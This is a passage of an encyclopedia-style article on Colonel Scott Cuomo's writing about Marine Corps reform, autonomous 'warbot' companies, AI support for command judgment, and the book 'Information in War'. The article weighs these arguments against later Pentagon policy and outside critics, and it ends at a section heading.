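# Scott Cuomo on battle networks, information and AI in war

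## Cuomo's career and his proposals for the Marine Corps, to 2022

Scott Cuomo is a colonel in the US Marine Corps who has written since the late 2010s, nearly always with co-authors, on how armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI) and unmanned systems. With fellow marines he argued for a Marine Corps built around small units with their own drones. With the scholars Benjamin Jensen and Christopher Whyte he studied how AI might affect command and why military organizations often struggle to use new technology well. Both lines of work rest on the view that the units, training and habits of thought around a machine limit how useful it can be.

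Much of the work concerns battle networks, which are the sensors, communications, people and weapons that together turn information about an enemy into decisions and action. Suppose a drone films a ship in a strait. A radio link carries the pictures to a command post, where an analyst compares them with other reports and identifies the ship as hostile. A commander then decides to attack, and a missile crew on the coast receives the coordinates and fires. Each step takes time and depends on the one before it, so a jammed radio or an overloaded analyst can make the missile useless.

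Officers expected AI to speed up the middle of this sequence. In *Not Yet Openly at War, But Still Mostly at Peace*, Cuomo, Garard and colleagues (2019) noted that commercial satellite firms such as Planet Labs were photographing the whole globe and sending down 1.4 million images a day, more than any staff of analysts can look through. They expected opponents to go from sensing to deciding "at machine speed", with or without a human in between. Software can pick the ship out of the pictures, and software aboard the weapon can carry on after jamming has cut the radio link. *Marines in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in the professional journal *Marine Corps Gazette*, adopted the phrase "technological tsunami" from Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense.

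Cuomo's background is in the infantry. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' official biography, *Colonel Scott Cuomo*, he fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, directed the Infantry Officer Course, and worked as a planner at the headquarters of Marine aviation. The last posting may help explain why his articles mention the price of jets so often. He then joined the Commandant's Strategist Program at Georgetown University, where he co-wrote the proposals of 2018 to 2020. The publisher of Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo's *Information in War* (2022) calls him "the Marine Corps representative" on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and defense. He was not a commissioner, and the commission's *Staff List* for its final report does not name him among the staff or outside contributors, so the title probably describes a liaison role, though its exact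 duties remain unclear. He later commanded the 2d Light Armored Reconnaissance Battalion and in 2022 moved to the Pentagon's policy office, where he became senior Marine adviser on force development and emerging capabilities. He then took a second command, at Quantico.

### The warbot company

Cuomo's first proposals concerned the training of infantry leaders. In *When Dauntless Isn't Enough*, Scales, Cuomo and Cummings (2018) pointed out that infantry had taken more than 80 percent of American casualties since 1945, yet only 19 percent of the Marine Corps' 648 active rifle squads had the fully trained sergeant that the service's own rules required. The Corps was meanwhile paying $130 million to $150 million for each F-35 jet. They proposed a school for infantry leaders modeled on Top Gun, the Navy's course for fighter pilots.

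That article came out in January 2018, the same month Defense Secretary James Mattis put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism. The change left the Corps open to criticism because it still sized itself to land two brigades on a defended shore. The United States had last made a large landing of that kind at Inchon, Korea, in 1950, and the Senate Armed Services Committee was publicly asking whether one could survive modern missiles.

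In June, Cummings, Cuomo and colleagues (2018), in *Marine Warbot Companies*, proposed another purpose for the Corps. Two of the four authors were infantry officers and two, Olivia Garard and Noah Spataro, were drone officers. They would add more than 100 autonomous weapons to an ordinary rifle company, along with small reconnaissance drones and loitering munitions, aircraft that circle until they find a target and then fly into it. The company would help the fleet control the sea by sensing, striking and maneuvering on its own, from Navy ships or from hiding places in thick vegetation along the western Pacific's island chains.

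The proposed company would have a much longer reach than one relying on rifles. A standard rifle is effective to about 800 meters. The Switchblade, a loitering munition that the Corps had just ordered, reaches six miles, and autonomous aircraft had already flown 500 miles, 50 more than the F-35B's combat radius. The paper also compared the company with the Corps' existing plans for fighting from temporary island bases. It cited an estimate by Robert Owen, a retired Air Force colonel, that 36 F-35Bs working from three mobile refueling points would need 666 tons of cargo a day to keep flying, not counting any other supplies for the force. A company that relies on batteries and light munitions would need far less support from the Navy.

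Each weapon would have four settings:

1. Safe, in which it does not operate.
2. Control by a marine who has it in line of sight.
3. Control by a marine beyond line of sight.
4. Full autonomy, for use when an enemy interferes with the control links.

Even in the fourth setting, a human "starts the loop". Specially selected leaders who understand the algorithms would assign each weapon a sector to hunt in, under rules of engagement fixed beforehand. Humans would therefore make their decisions earlier, choosing an area and a set of rules rather than a target. This is a coherent answer to jamming, but it relies heavily on software to tell a troop ship from a ferry without help, and the paper includes no test results for that task.

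They also wanted American leaders to explain the weapons to Beijing in some detail, as nuclear powers do with theirs, so that China would know the consequences of attacking an ally. They did not discuss the drawback that the weapons become easier to deceive as an opponent learns more about how they choose targets.

### The imagined war of 2025

Readers asked for details, and in September Cuomo, Garard and colleagues (2018) described a scenario set in 2025 in *How the Marines will Help the U.S. Navy and America's Allies Win*. It also shows a full-scale battle network.

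Military and commercial surveillance detects a fleet carrying many thousands of assault troops 300 miles from an allied territory where undersea data cables come ashore. The fleet is moving at about 16 knots, which gives the American maritime commander roughly 20 hours. One warbot company, about 200 marines in more than 12 teams, is already in the country. It drives to its positions in three hours, using all-terrain vehicles and local transport, and hides there with more than 100 loitering munitions. Most of these have a range of a few dozen miles, but a handful can carry 20 pounds up to 500 miles.

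The commander sends three more companies. Tiltrotor aircraft bring one from a ship 500 miles away in three hours. Another arrives at about the same time in missile-armed fast attack craft. The third flies 1,200 miles from a forward base in five hours. More than 1,000 personnel now wait with nearly 1,000 loitering munitions, and logistics marines can 3D-print hundreds more nearby. When the fleet has ten hours left to sail, Washington and its allies tell the enemy's leaders what lies ahead of it. The scenario ends before the enemy responds. In the 2019 version, Cuomo and colleagues were "inclined to think" that Beijing would call off the attack.

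Some of the arithmetic is loose. Four companies of 200 make 800 marines, so allied or supporting troops must account for the rest, and the three reinforcing companies would have to bring close to 300 munitions each. A more serious weakness is that the enemy does almost nothing for ten hours. No one jams the network, shoots at the tiltrotors or fires missiles at the positions, although the proposal's case for change rested on China's ability to do such things. The scenario is best read as an illustration of how fast small units could gather unopposed.

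The article closed with ten requests to the Corps, including wide fielding of loitering munitions, a dedicated naval network to find targets and direct the weapons, older and better-trained small-unit leaders, and an aviation plan that gave serious attention to small drones. By the article's count, less than one percent of the 2018 aviation plan acknowledged such drones.

In *Marine Warbot Companies are a Right of Boom Solution* (2018), the Australian defense editor Ewen Levick granted that the companies would be a credible deterrent to invasion. But he argued that China was unlikely to risk open war for an island when it had already occupied reefs above at least seven undersea cables without starting one. It had used fishermen, coast guards, oil rigs, state media and legal claims. Levick wrote that warbots "may blunt an amphibious assault" but questioned whether they would "blunt news stories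 and oil rigs."

The four marines replied in October with *Not Yet Openly at War, but Still Mostly at Peace* (Cuomo, Spataro and colleagues, 2018). It used the new defense strategy's terms for four layers of forces: a "contact" layer that competes short of war, a "blunt" layer that slows an attack, a "surge" layer that wins the war, and a layer that defends the homeland. They said their companies belonged mainly in the contact layer. The companies would stay permanently in places such as the South China Sea, the Strait of Malacca, the Bab-el-Mandeb between Yemen and Djibouti, the Barents Sea and the Bering Strait, where they would train with allies, board suspicious ships, watch sea traffic and help after disasters. American warships that sail past a disputed reef and leave change little, because the harassment of local fishermen resumes once they have gone.

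This is a fair reply to Levick, but it changes the argument. The peacetime benefit comes from presence, for which a company needs boats, radios and local friends far more than 100 autonomous weapons. Cuomo and his colleagues still had no answer on state media or legal claims beyond saying that marines would act alongside other agencies. When they condensed the series for the *Gazette* in 2019, they wrote of "amphibious close combat units" and gave figures for the plan: more than 50 small task forces deployed within five years, more than 100 fast attack craft, and about 25 large amphibious ships instead of the 38 the Corps was asking for.

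By then Cuomo was also working with Jensen and Whyte on AI in wargames and on the article "Algorithms at War".

### Force Design 2030 and its critics

General David Berger became commandant, the head of the Marine Corps, in 2019 and published Force Design 2030 the following spring. The plan traded the Corps' tanks, much of its cannon artillery and some of its aircraft and infantry for long-range missiles, many more drones and small dispersed units that could operate within reach of Chinese weapons. In testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2020), the Corps named a ground-based anti-ship missile as its highest priority for modernizing its ground forces.

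The reform clearly resembles the 2018 articles, but this does not show that they shaped it. Berger had taken part in wargames with many of the marines who were debating the service's future, and others were proposing similar weapons at the time.

Critics soon objected that the plan was too focused on the Pacific, that it would make the Corps less useful elsewhere, and that ten years was too short to acquire so many new weapons. In *Getting the Context of Marine Corps Reform Right*, Cummings, Cuomo and colleagues (2020) answered the second objection by considering how the new forces would have done in Mosul, the Iraqi city that the Islamic State lost in 2017 after nine months of fighting. Dispersed special operations teams had been central there. An after-action report called armed surveillance aircraft "the king of the urban battlefield", and in the two years before the battle unmanned aircraft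 had played a part in at least 50,301 of 61,723 air strikes. Guided rockets had also proved valuable, and Berger was raising the number of rocket batteries from seven to 21. This evidence supports the claim that the new equipment has uses beyond the Pacific, but it does not settle whether the Corps could spare the old equipment, because the comparison leaves out what tanks did in Mosul. Cummings, Cuomo and colleagues also asked for a dedicated experimental force, with Navy ships attached, that would stay together for the whole trial period, instead of units borrowed between deployments.

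In 2022 the quarrel became public and bitter. War on the Rocks' *On Future Wars and the Marine Corps* lists among the critics the retired generals Paul Van Riper and Jack Sheehan, the writer Bing West and the former Navy secretary Jim Webb. They disputed how Berger had reached his decisions, what the Corps was for, and how infantry, armor, artillery and aircraft should fight together. In a line quoted in *Small Wars Journal*, Van Riper wrote that the Corps was becoming "a mere shadow of what was once a feared fighting force". One signatory, giving an insider's estimate rather than a survey result, said that over 90 percent of retired Marine generals were gravely concerned.

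Cuomo answered critics of Force Design 2030 under his own name that July. In *On-the-Ground Truth and Force Design 2030 Reconciliation*, Cuomo (2022) responded to five complaints: a closed process, weaker ground forces, weaker aviation, impossible logistics, and a lack of support from the Navy and other commanders. He answered the first by pointing to years of open debate in print. He answered the last by quoting the chief of naval operations and the American commander in Europe, who had both praised the new units before Congress.

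Critics claimed that the infantry would shrink by more than 41 percent, and Cuomo replied that the cut was 10 to 20 percent. He said the number of battalions would fall from 24 to 21 and each would lose 60 to 100 of its 896 marines. Those figures give a cut of about 18 to 22 percent, which is slightly more than he said and roughly half of what the critics claimed.

Cuomo argued against keeping the Marine Corps' tanks, even though he believed he owed his life to Marine tank crews in Iraq. His reasons were that a modernized M1, at nearly 80 tons, is too heavy for the Navy's air-cushion landing craft, and that the Army could lend armor when marines needed it. Borrowing armor works only if the Army can get there in time, which is much of what the critics doubted.

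His proposals for aviation and logistics drew on recent trials. The 1st Battalion, 2nd Marines, had spread out over an area 550 miles long and 225 miles wide and met its reconnaissance needs with its own small drones. One of its companies had expected four F-35Bs and got one. Cuomo's own marines, from the 2d Light Armored Reconnaissance Battalion, had spent May and June 2022 in the Baltic with Task Force 61/2, an experimental group under the US 6th Fleet. They watched the sea from Estonia and used Stalker drones to help gather targeting data for naval weapons. After their transport flights were delayed six times in ten days, they packed their equipment into cases and sea bags and crossed the world within 96 hours, mostly by commercial means. When a radar failed, they bought a cable in an Estonian town and had the radar running again in under an hour. Estonian forces gave them access to mess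 halls, fuel and ferries.

These observations are useful, though they come from a commander with a stake in the result. They show that a small unit can live on little in a friendly country at peace. Cuomo conceded that everything had happened in the contact layer, and that nobody yet knew how to resupply such units once an enemy started shooting. He proposed a summit at Camp Lejeune, where the critics could watch the new units at work. The dispute continued, and Congress later took up a bill requiring a study of the reform. The reform's defenders complained in War on the Rocks that no opponent had ever commissioned such a study.

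### What the Corps had adopted by 2026

The Corps adopted much of the proposed equipment and part of the proposed mission. Cuomo reported in 2022 that it would field 3,659 loitering munitions to infantry and reconnaissance units and had lengthened infantry training by six weeks for enlisted marines and three for officers. He described the munitions as remotely piloted, which matches the second and third settings of the warbot weapons but not the fourth, which is autonomous. In March 2022 the Corps began converting the 3d Marines, a traditional infantry regiment in Hawaii, into a littoral regiment for coasts and islands, and marines have since practiced "stand-in" operations in the island chain nearest China, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Force Design* page. Stand-in forces are small units meant to stay within range of enemy weapons, which is close to what the four marines had asked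 for in October 2018. In November 2026 the *Marine Corps Gazette* was still publishing articles on how to make these forces work.

The larger reorganization did not follow. Cuomo and his co-authors had wanted the Corps to design everything else, including its ships, around the small unit. The Corps has no warbot companies by that name and no fleet of 100 fast attack craft. In its *Force Design Update October 2025* (2025), it still described the air-ground task force, in sizes up to the brigade and the much larger expeditionary force, as its "enduring strength".

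## AI and the commander's judgment, 2018 to 2020

In June 2018, the month the first warbot article appeared, Cuomo also published a proposal for using AI to support commanders. In *Wargaming with Athena*, Jensen, Cuomo and Whyte (2018) argued that AI would matter less in smarter missiles than in battle networks that combine software with human creativity. They wanted to find out how software could support operational judgment, a commander's trained ability to decide well with incomplete and doubtful information, and proposed to start with wargames.

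### The Athena wargame

The first obstacle was a lack of data. Software that advises commanders has to learn from many recorded decisions, and the armed forces had few. They had some databases from exercises, but nobody had put these into a form the software could use. Commercial computer games could supply such records in large numbers. Jensen was already directing experiments with a gaming platform called Athena at Marine Corps University, and Cuomo and his co-authors wanted thousands of people to play on it.

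In a typical session, an officer would log on to plan an air assault in support of an amphibious landing. A voice assistant would explain the tactical tasks and give examples from history. The software would record the officer's choices, such as the use of cover and whether fields of fire intersected. At the end, it would compare the officer with the best players and suggest improvements.

The records would also make Athena a test bed. Developers could add an AI logistics aid and see whether players did better. Researchers could look for habits, such as planning only around the enemy and forgetting the terrain, and test whether pointing them out changed the result. Athena would also automate red-teaming, which means probing a plan as an opponent would. With enough data, it would fight simulated operations by itself and propose new tactics, which human players could try out in tournaments.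 General Robert Neller, then the commandant, had asked for an "Ender's Game battle lab", after the novel in which a military school uses games to find its best commanders.

Part of this existed by June 2018. Jensen's team had held tournaments to choose the game engines, and in one of them, Sea Dragon 3.0, players fought a contemporary Russian force. The team was still designing the data system with Army and Marine Corps commands. The authors reported no trial in which an AI aid had changed how well anyone played. The method is also limited because a player risks nobody's life and the game's designers decide in advance what counts as success, so software trained on records of play could learn to win the game without learning much about war.

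The authors were nevertheless sure that AI would augment but "never replace" operational judgment. They reasoned that expert judgment combines instinct, mastery of a skill and awareness of the situation, and that people acquire it by competing in chaotic conditions. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called the instinct *coup d'oeil*, an inward eye for what is changing on a battlefield. Because software learns from past behavior and known rules, the authors thought its performance would have a ceiling and it would sometimes make serious mistakes. They illustrated this with Alan Turing's thoughts on chess-playing machines, a poor example because a computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. In the same conclusion they also wrote that AI was "unlikely" to replace *coup d'oeil*, which is a much easier claim to defend.

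### Machines that learn, sense and move

A year later, Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2019) returned to the subject at greater length in *Algorithms at War*, published in *International Studies Review*. Their example of AI in wargaming came from China, where a system called CASIA-Prophet had beaten teams of human players by a wide margin in 2017. They gave no results from Athena.

They sorted AI by what the machines do and by the level of war at which armed forces use them. The tactical level is the single battle, the operational level is the campaign, and the strategic level is a state's use of its power to reach its goals. Some of their examples were:

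| Machines that | Tactical | Operational | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn | Predict enemy attacks | Anticipate a joint force's supply needs | Forecast which forces will be ready for war |
| Sense | Gauge local opinion from meetings, radio and social media | Tailor propaganda to particular groups | Predict which inflammatory stories voters will share, and write them |
| Move | Fly unmanned aircraft alongside crewed fighters | Attack an aircraft carrier with a swarm of drones | Coerce a rival with a swarm too fast to defend against |

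Their supply example was the Tomahawk cruise missile. An Arleigh Burke-class destroyer carries 56 of them, at about $1.4 million each, and cannot reload at sea. It has to sail to a port, often days away, where loading takes another day or two. If the port is three days away, loading takes two days, and new missiles need ten days to reach the port, a crew that orders them on leaving for port is back in position after 15 days, including seven spent waiting for the missiles. If software detects the rising pace of strikes and sends the missiles ahead, as Amazon ships goods before customers order them, the crew avoids that wait and is back after eight days.

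A wrong forecast would do more harm to the Navy than to Amazon. The authors estimated the global stock at 3,000 to 4,000 missiles, so fully loading ten destroyers would take 14 to 19 percent of it, and missiles sent to the wrong ocean would be useless for weeks. The authors themselves pointed out that such a supply system depends on communications, and that an enemy could jam the satellites or cut the undersea cables.

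Even a system that works adds little to military power until people learn to use it. The authors borrowed a distinction from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who calls the technology the "hardware" of military power and the way an organization uses it the "software". Software in this sense means doctrine, training and recruitment. The aircraft carrier, for example, gave navies an advantage only once they had worked out how to fight with it. Theorists of the 1980s and 1990s had expected sensors, computers and precision weapons to bring a revolution in military affairs, a sweeping change in warfare. The authors did not take a side on whether AI would bring one, but asked what would hinder it.

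### Limits to integration

Some of the obstacles lie in fitting AI into an armed force. The authors began with the law and Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which they took to be a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Rivals might accept no such limit. Russia planned to make more than 30 percent of its combat formations autonomous by 2025, and its officials called United Nations efforts to restrict such weapons premature. The authors suspected that Moscow hoped legal restraints would bind only the United States. Chinese military thinkers also favored more autonomy than the Americans did, which the authors attributed partly to Chinese comfort with centralized control.

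A military service's culture can delay its adoption of a technology for decades. In August 1939, a month before German mechanized forces invaded Poland, advocates of horse cavalry in the US Army still claimed that Polish horsemen could stop tanks by firing at gaps in the armor from 40 to 50 meters.

The paper's main modern example was naval aviation. The Air Force had flown armed drones for about 17 years, and in 2016 its Predators and Reapers carried out more than 3,000 strikes against the Islamic State. Navy and Marine aviation had not accepted any armed semi-autonomous aircraft, although marines on the ground had been sending urgent requests since 2004. Fewer than 1,000 of the 185,000 active-duty marines had jobs focused on unmanned systems, and none of those systems were armed. In early 2018 an assistant secretary of the Navy wrote to the leaders of both services that they had a "strategic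 imperative" to exploit the technology.

Technology alone cannot explain the delay, because the Air Force already had the aircraft. The cause is less clear. The authors blamed the culture of the aviation branches, citing, among other sources, an earlier piece by Cuomo, who had been a planner at Marine aviation headquarters. They did not consider other explanations, such as cost or the possibility of borrowing the Air Force's drones.

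They said less about improvised use, in which units find their own uses for a technology and the results, good or bad, affect what the rest of the force adopts. Improvised use has since mattered a great deal in Ukraine. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the country's battle-management software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas. It grew one application at a time as units asked for more, and it now coordinates drones, sensors and live video. American attempts to design such a network from the top down have moved more slowly.

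### Limits to calculation

The authors' other set of limits concerns decisions, and would remain even if an armed force adopted AI smoothly. They imagined a city with hundreds of thousands of civilians, where intelligence staff load hundreds of pictures of enemy fighters into a flawed image-recognition system. The system feeds armed drones that attack a match on sight. They had in mind a real failure, in which Google's photo software labeled pictures of Black people as gorillas.

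A much better system would still be dangerous, because civilians far outnumber fighters. Suppose that 300 fighters are hiding among 300,000 civilians, and that the software identifies 90 percent of the fighters and mistakes only one civilian in 1,000 for a fighter. It would pick out 270 fighters and 300 civilians, so more than half of its targets would be civilians.

Other errors come from what people choose to count. In 1966 the analyst Andrew Marshall complained that comparisons of military power left out logistics, geography and training. Software that counts tanks will repeat the mistake unless it also has data on which tanks are in repair and which have trained crews. Leaders may also ignore a sound analysis in favor of a vivid memory or a familiar comparison. Personal meetings with Soviet leaders swayed President Carter in 1979 more than intelligence estimates did, and in 1965 American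 officials thought about Vietnam by analogy with Korea.

Enemies also adapt, often cheaply. The French military and the Dutch police had already tried using eagles against drones.

Resolve is even harder to calculate. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy mainly needed to know how far the Soviet Union would go to protect its missile sites. Image recognition might have counted the launchers sooner, but it could not have told him that, because machine-learning software infers from past patterns and has trouble when a new situation does not match them. The authors added that Ukraine would not necessarily back down if Vladimir Putin sent an autonomous brigade to its border. In 2022 Ukraine fought back against a full-scale invasion by a stronger neighbor, which fits their view that military power does not settle a contest of wills.

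### The ghost in the machine

Cuomo and his coauthors worried most that leaders would stop questioning the software's conclusions. They called this the "ghost in the machine", a phrase from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A commander who receives a warning that an attack is probably coming may not understand the system well enough to challenge it. Even a commander with doubts may keep quiet, since ignoring a plausible warning could look like misconduct if the attack came. The faster the system works, the less time there is to question it, so the order a commander gives is largely determined by assumptions in the code.

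They proposed to teach soldiers, commanders and civilian leaders when to doubt an AI system's output, hold people accountable for how they use AI, and confine each system to narrower tasks under closer oversight. They also called for experiments on how people come to trust such systems. The proposals were sensible but general, and left out who could overrule a warning and how quickly. Athena could have helped, for example by giving players an occasional false warning and counting how many noticed.

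Oversight has proved difficult. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog found that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow its guidelines (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). In June President Trump had signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum calls for AI that is "steerable, and controllable", according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). It also reverses several of the previous administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

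### What Directive 3000.09 permits

The authors wrongly described the directive as "a 2017 regulation that prohibits the development of lethal autonomous systems". The requirement they then quoted, that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is not a ban. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and the version in force when they wrote neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, as CSIS explained in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

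The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and senior officials must approve it again before troops receive it. Some weapons are exempt, including those that attack only targets a human has selected and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. It adds that "human judgment" means people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually.

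A ban would have ruled out Cuomo's warbot company, whose weapons had a fully autonomous setting. Under the 2023 text, such a weapon would need senior approval even if marines usually steered it themselves.

In practice, though, the directive may have held such weapons back. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional report that identified no weapon that had gone through the senior review, and according to Lawfare, some Pentagon leaders treated the review as a barrier to developing autonomous systems. If so, officials' reading of the directive held the weapons back even though its text did not ban them, which supports the authors' larger argument about institutions better than a real ban would have.

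Trump's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September 2026, to update the directive. It is unclear whether the new version has appeared. CSIS wants it to cover the software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the drones and munitions that carry out the attack. The systems behind the paper's "ghost" would then face the same review as the weapons.

### Strike before planning

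The authors predicted that drone swarms would spread quickly because they fit the procedures armed forces already have for precision strikes. They expected AI for planning wars and reading an enemy's intentions to spread more slowly.

The first half of the prediction is right about drones but premature about swarms. CSIS estimates that drones now fly about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Most still need people, and a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, can take a team of three to six. Software routinely helps with navigation and target recognition, but CSIS judges that no country has fielded a fully autonomous drone, though Russia's V2U comes closest.

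The evidence on planning is mixed. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a formal program and in effect the backbone of its joint command network. Maven was built for intelligence and targeting, and CSIS says it does not provide the shared picture that commanders need to plan missions and coordinate thousands of drones. This fits the authors' forecast. But planners have also begun to use general-purpose AI models. In a report on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a list of applications that includes operational planning, modeling and simulation. A headquarters can adopt these commercial models without a new weapon or a new type of unit, which avoids some of the obstacles the authors described. It is not publicly known how widely planners rely on the models or whether they produce better plans with them.

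### Whether judgment can be replaced

Some people who have commanded in combat still argue that AI will never replace judgment. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. Ramos gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos argues that software can compute but cannot judge, and that a human must make the decision in close combat, where a child by the road may be playing or planting a bomb.

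The story is at least as good an argument for AI assistance. An experienced leader with good information made the wrong decision, and Ramos accepts that software might have prevented it by flagging contradictions between the reports. One incident cannot show whether a machine would have decided better or worse. CASIA-Prophet's victory cannot show this either, because a wargame leaves out much of what makes war confusing. The authors' "never" was a prediction about technology that neither their account of expertise nor later experience can support. Their case for keeping a person responsible for the use of force is stronger, because it would hold even if software came to make better decisions than people.

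Software could also displace judgment without matching it, if commanders got used to accepting its advice. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or peril?*, published in February, is more worried than the three authors, who expected bureaucracy and human habits to blunt the effect of AI. McCauley argues that AI decision-support tools could change how leaders weigh the use of violence and choose targets, which could shift the norms and thresholds of war and create a serious danger of escalation. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, sees the gravest long-term risk in bringing AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons, where a leader who trusted a false warning might have no chance to correct the mistake.

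## "Information in War": the theory and its historical cases, 2022

*Algorithms at War* listed obstacles that could keep armed forces from using AI well, but it did not explain why some forces overcome them. The same three authors took up that question in *Information in War*, a book that grew out of a 2015 request for Cuomo to study the military's AI programs. They argue that new information technology gives a military an advantage only if the organization and its ideas about war can both change.

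*Information in War* bases its argument on four historical cases: radar (1902 to 1941), the SAGE air-defense computers (1948 to 1956), the revolution in military affairs (1980 to 2000), and the arming of the Predator drone (1993 to 2001). *Foreign Affairs*, in a line quoted by the book's publisher, described it as less about the military promise of AI than about why that promise may go unfulfilled. The military historian Heather Venable was more critical in a longer review for *Air and Space Power Journal*, where she valued the cases but doubted several of the book's inferences.

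### Two ideas from Claude Shannon

*Information in War* takes its main concepts from Claude Shannon, the mathematician and engineer who founded information theory. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon defined a channel's capacity as the highest rate at which it can carry information, in bits per second. Source coding uses the statistics of a source to turn its messages into signals. Morse code, for example, gives E, the most common letter in English, a single dot.

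A channel's capacity is the limit of log₂ N(T) / T as T grows, where N(T) is the number of different signals the channel allows in a time T. A teletype with 32 symbols of equal length carries five bits per symbol, so at ten symbols a second its capacity is 50 bits per second. Suppose a source uses four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A code that gives every letter a signal of the same length needs two bits per letter, so the line carries 25 letters a second. The average information per letter, −Σ p log₂ p, is 1.75 bits, so a code with shorter signals for the common letters can raise the rate to about 28.6 letters a second, the maximum for any code.

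*Information in War* adapts the term "channel capacity" to mean how easily information moves through an organization. Reports and new ideas circulate in an open structure, but in a closed one, old software and the offices that maintain it block them. Jensen and colleagues conclude that the "more information in circulation, the higher the potential for change". Source coding becomes the mental schemas people use to make sense of a new technology, until the understanding is second nature. Resonance is high when a force can combine the technology with its ideas about fighting, and low otherwise.

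The analogy with Shannon's theory adds little to the plain terms. Openness has no unit, so it can't be given a number as Shannon's capacity can. Shannon also set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", but resonance depends entirely on meaning, because it requires an officer who hears about radar to see a use for it. More information does not always help, and Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo conceded in *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II* (2023) that it can just as easily mean the same ideas with minor variations. Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes Shannon's 1956 warning that the theory was "not necessarily relevant" to psychology, economics and other social sciences. The useful part of the book's version needs no mathematics. People have to hear of a new idea and also be able to imagine fighting with it, and an organization can fail at either.

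### Four combinations

Structure can be open or closed and resonance high or low, which gives four combinations. The authors set them out most plainly in four 2023 articles adapted from the book, each pairing an imagined future with historical precedents.

| | Ideas about war change | Ideas about war stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Structure changes** | Lasting innovation, as with British radar | Experiments and new units that serve old tactics, as with French radar |
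| **Structure stays the same** | New concepts that stall, as in the US Army of the 1990s | Stagnation, as with most drones before 2001 |

Venable complained that *Information in War* did not distinguish high from low resonance clearly enough. The term "high resonance" applies both when a technology fits what officers already believe and when its supporters change those beliefs until it fits. Changing beliefs is much harder, and anyone predicting the fate of a new system would want to know whether it will be necessary. Counting both cases as high resonance also means that almost any successful technology will appear to have had it.

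### Radar in Britain and France

In the early 1930s Britain relied on its own bombers to deter an attack because many people expected, as Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1932, that "the bomber will always get through". H. E. Wimperis, the head of scientific research at the Air Ministry, helped set up a committee under the scientist Henry Tizard to look for a defense. Wimperis also asked the radio researcher Robert Watson-Watt whether a "death ray" could disable an aircraft or its crew. Watson-Watt replied that it could not, but that radio waves might show where an aircraft was. In February 1935 a bomber flew through the beam of a BBC transmitter, and Watson-Watt's receiver picked up the reflection.

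The Royal Air Force then built a battle network around the discovery. Chain Home stations along the coast sent out pulses and timed the echoes. Operators telephoned their readings to a filter room, where staff combined reports from several stations into a single track for each raid. Controllers used the tracks to send up fighters and direct them by radio. Without such a network, squadrons would have had to fly constant patrols and hope to meet the enemy.

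Cuomo, Jensen and Whyte (2023), in *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part IV*, credit the result to civilian leaders, scientists and engineers, including Baldwin and later Winston Churchill, who agreed on what was wrong with the existing strategy. They point out that the system came together so late that even in 1938 fighter pilots could not have known the part they would play. In the book, Jensen and colleagues describe institutions "malleable" enough for a "tightknit cohort" to develop a different plan for air defense.

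France had the technology for radar. The engineer Pierre David detected aircraft by radio in 1934, before Watson-Watt's trial, and in 1935 a French company fitted the liner *Normandie* with a radio obstacle detector. Jensen and colleagues use France as their example of a country where new units and experiments were possible but old ideas about war prevailed. French leaders spread their money over several projects and never settled on one line of development, or on a way of fighting that used radar. Researchers left for private companies, and France built nothing like Chain Home.

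The contrast is good evidence that inventing radar was not enough, but weaker evidence that French ideas were to blame. France's failure to choose between projects and its loss of researchers are also problems of organization, so France could fit equally well in the bottom row of the table. Geography differed too. German bombers had to cross the sea to reach Britain, so coastal stations had a clear view of them, while France shared a land border with Germany.

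In *Information Technology and Military Power*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay gives more weight to the nature of the problem. According to Grossman's summary in *Book Review*, the Royal Air Force succeeded because it faced a well-defined task, the defense of an island, and met it with a centralized organization that handled reports in a standard way. Susan Landau, a computer scientist writing in the same roundtable, mentions 1,000 posts where observers watched for incoming aircraft. A network of that size would have worked badly if each post had experimented with its own procedure.

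Lindsay's account and the book's can both be right if they describe different years. In 1935 air defense needed scientists who were free to question the belief that bombers could not be stopped, and by 1940 it needed discipline. If so, openness helps at one stage and can do harm at another, and a choice between "open" and "closed" leaves out that possibility.

### SAGE and the young Air Force

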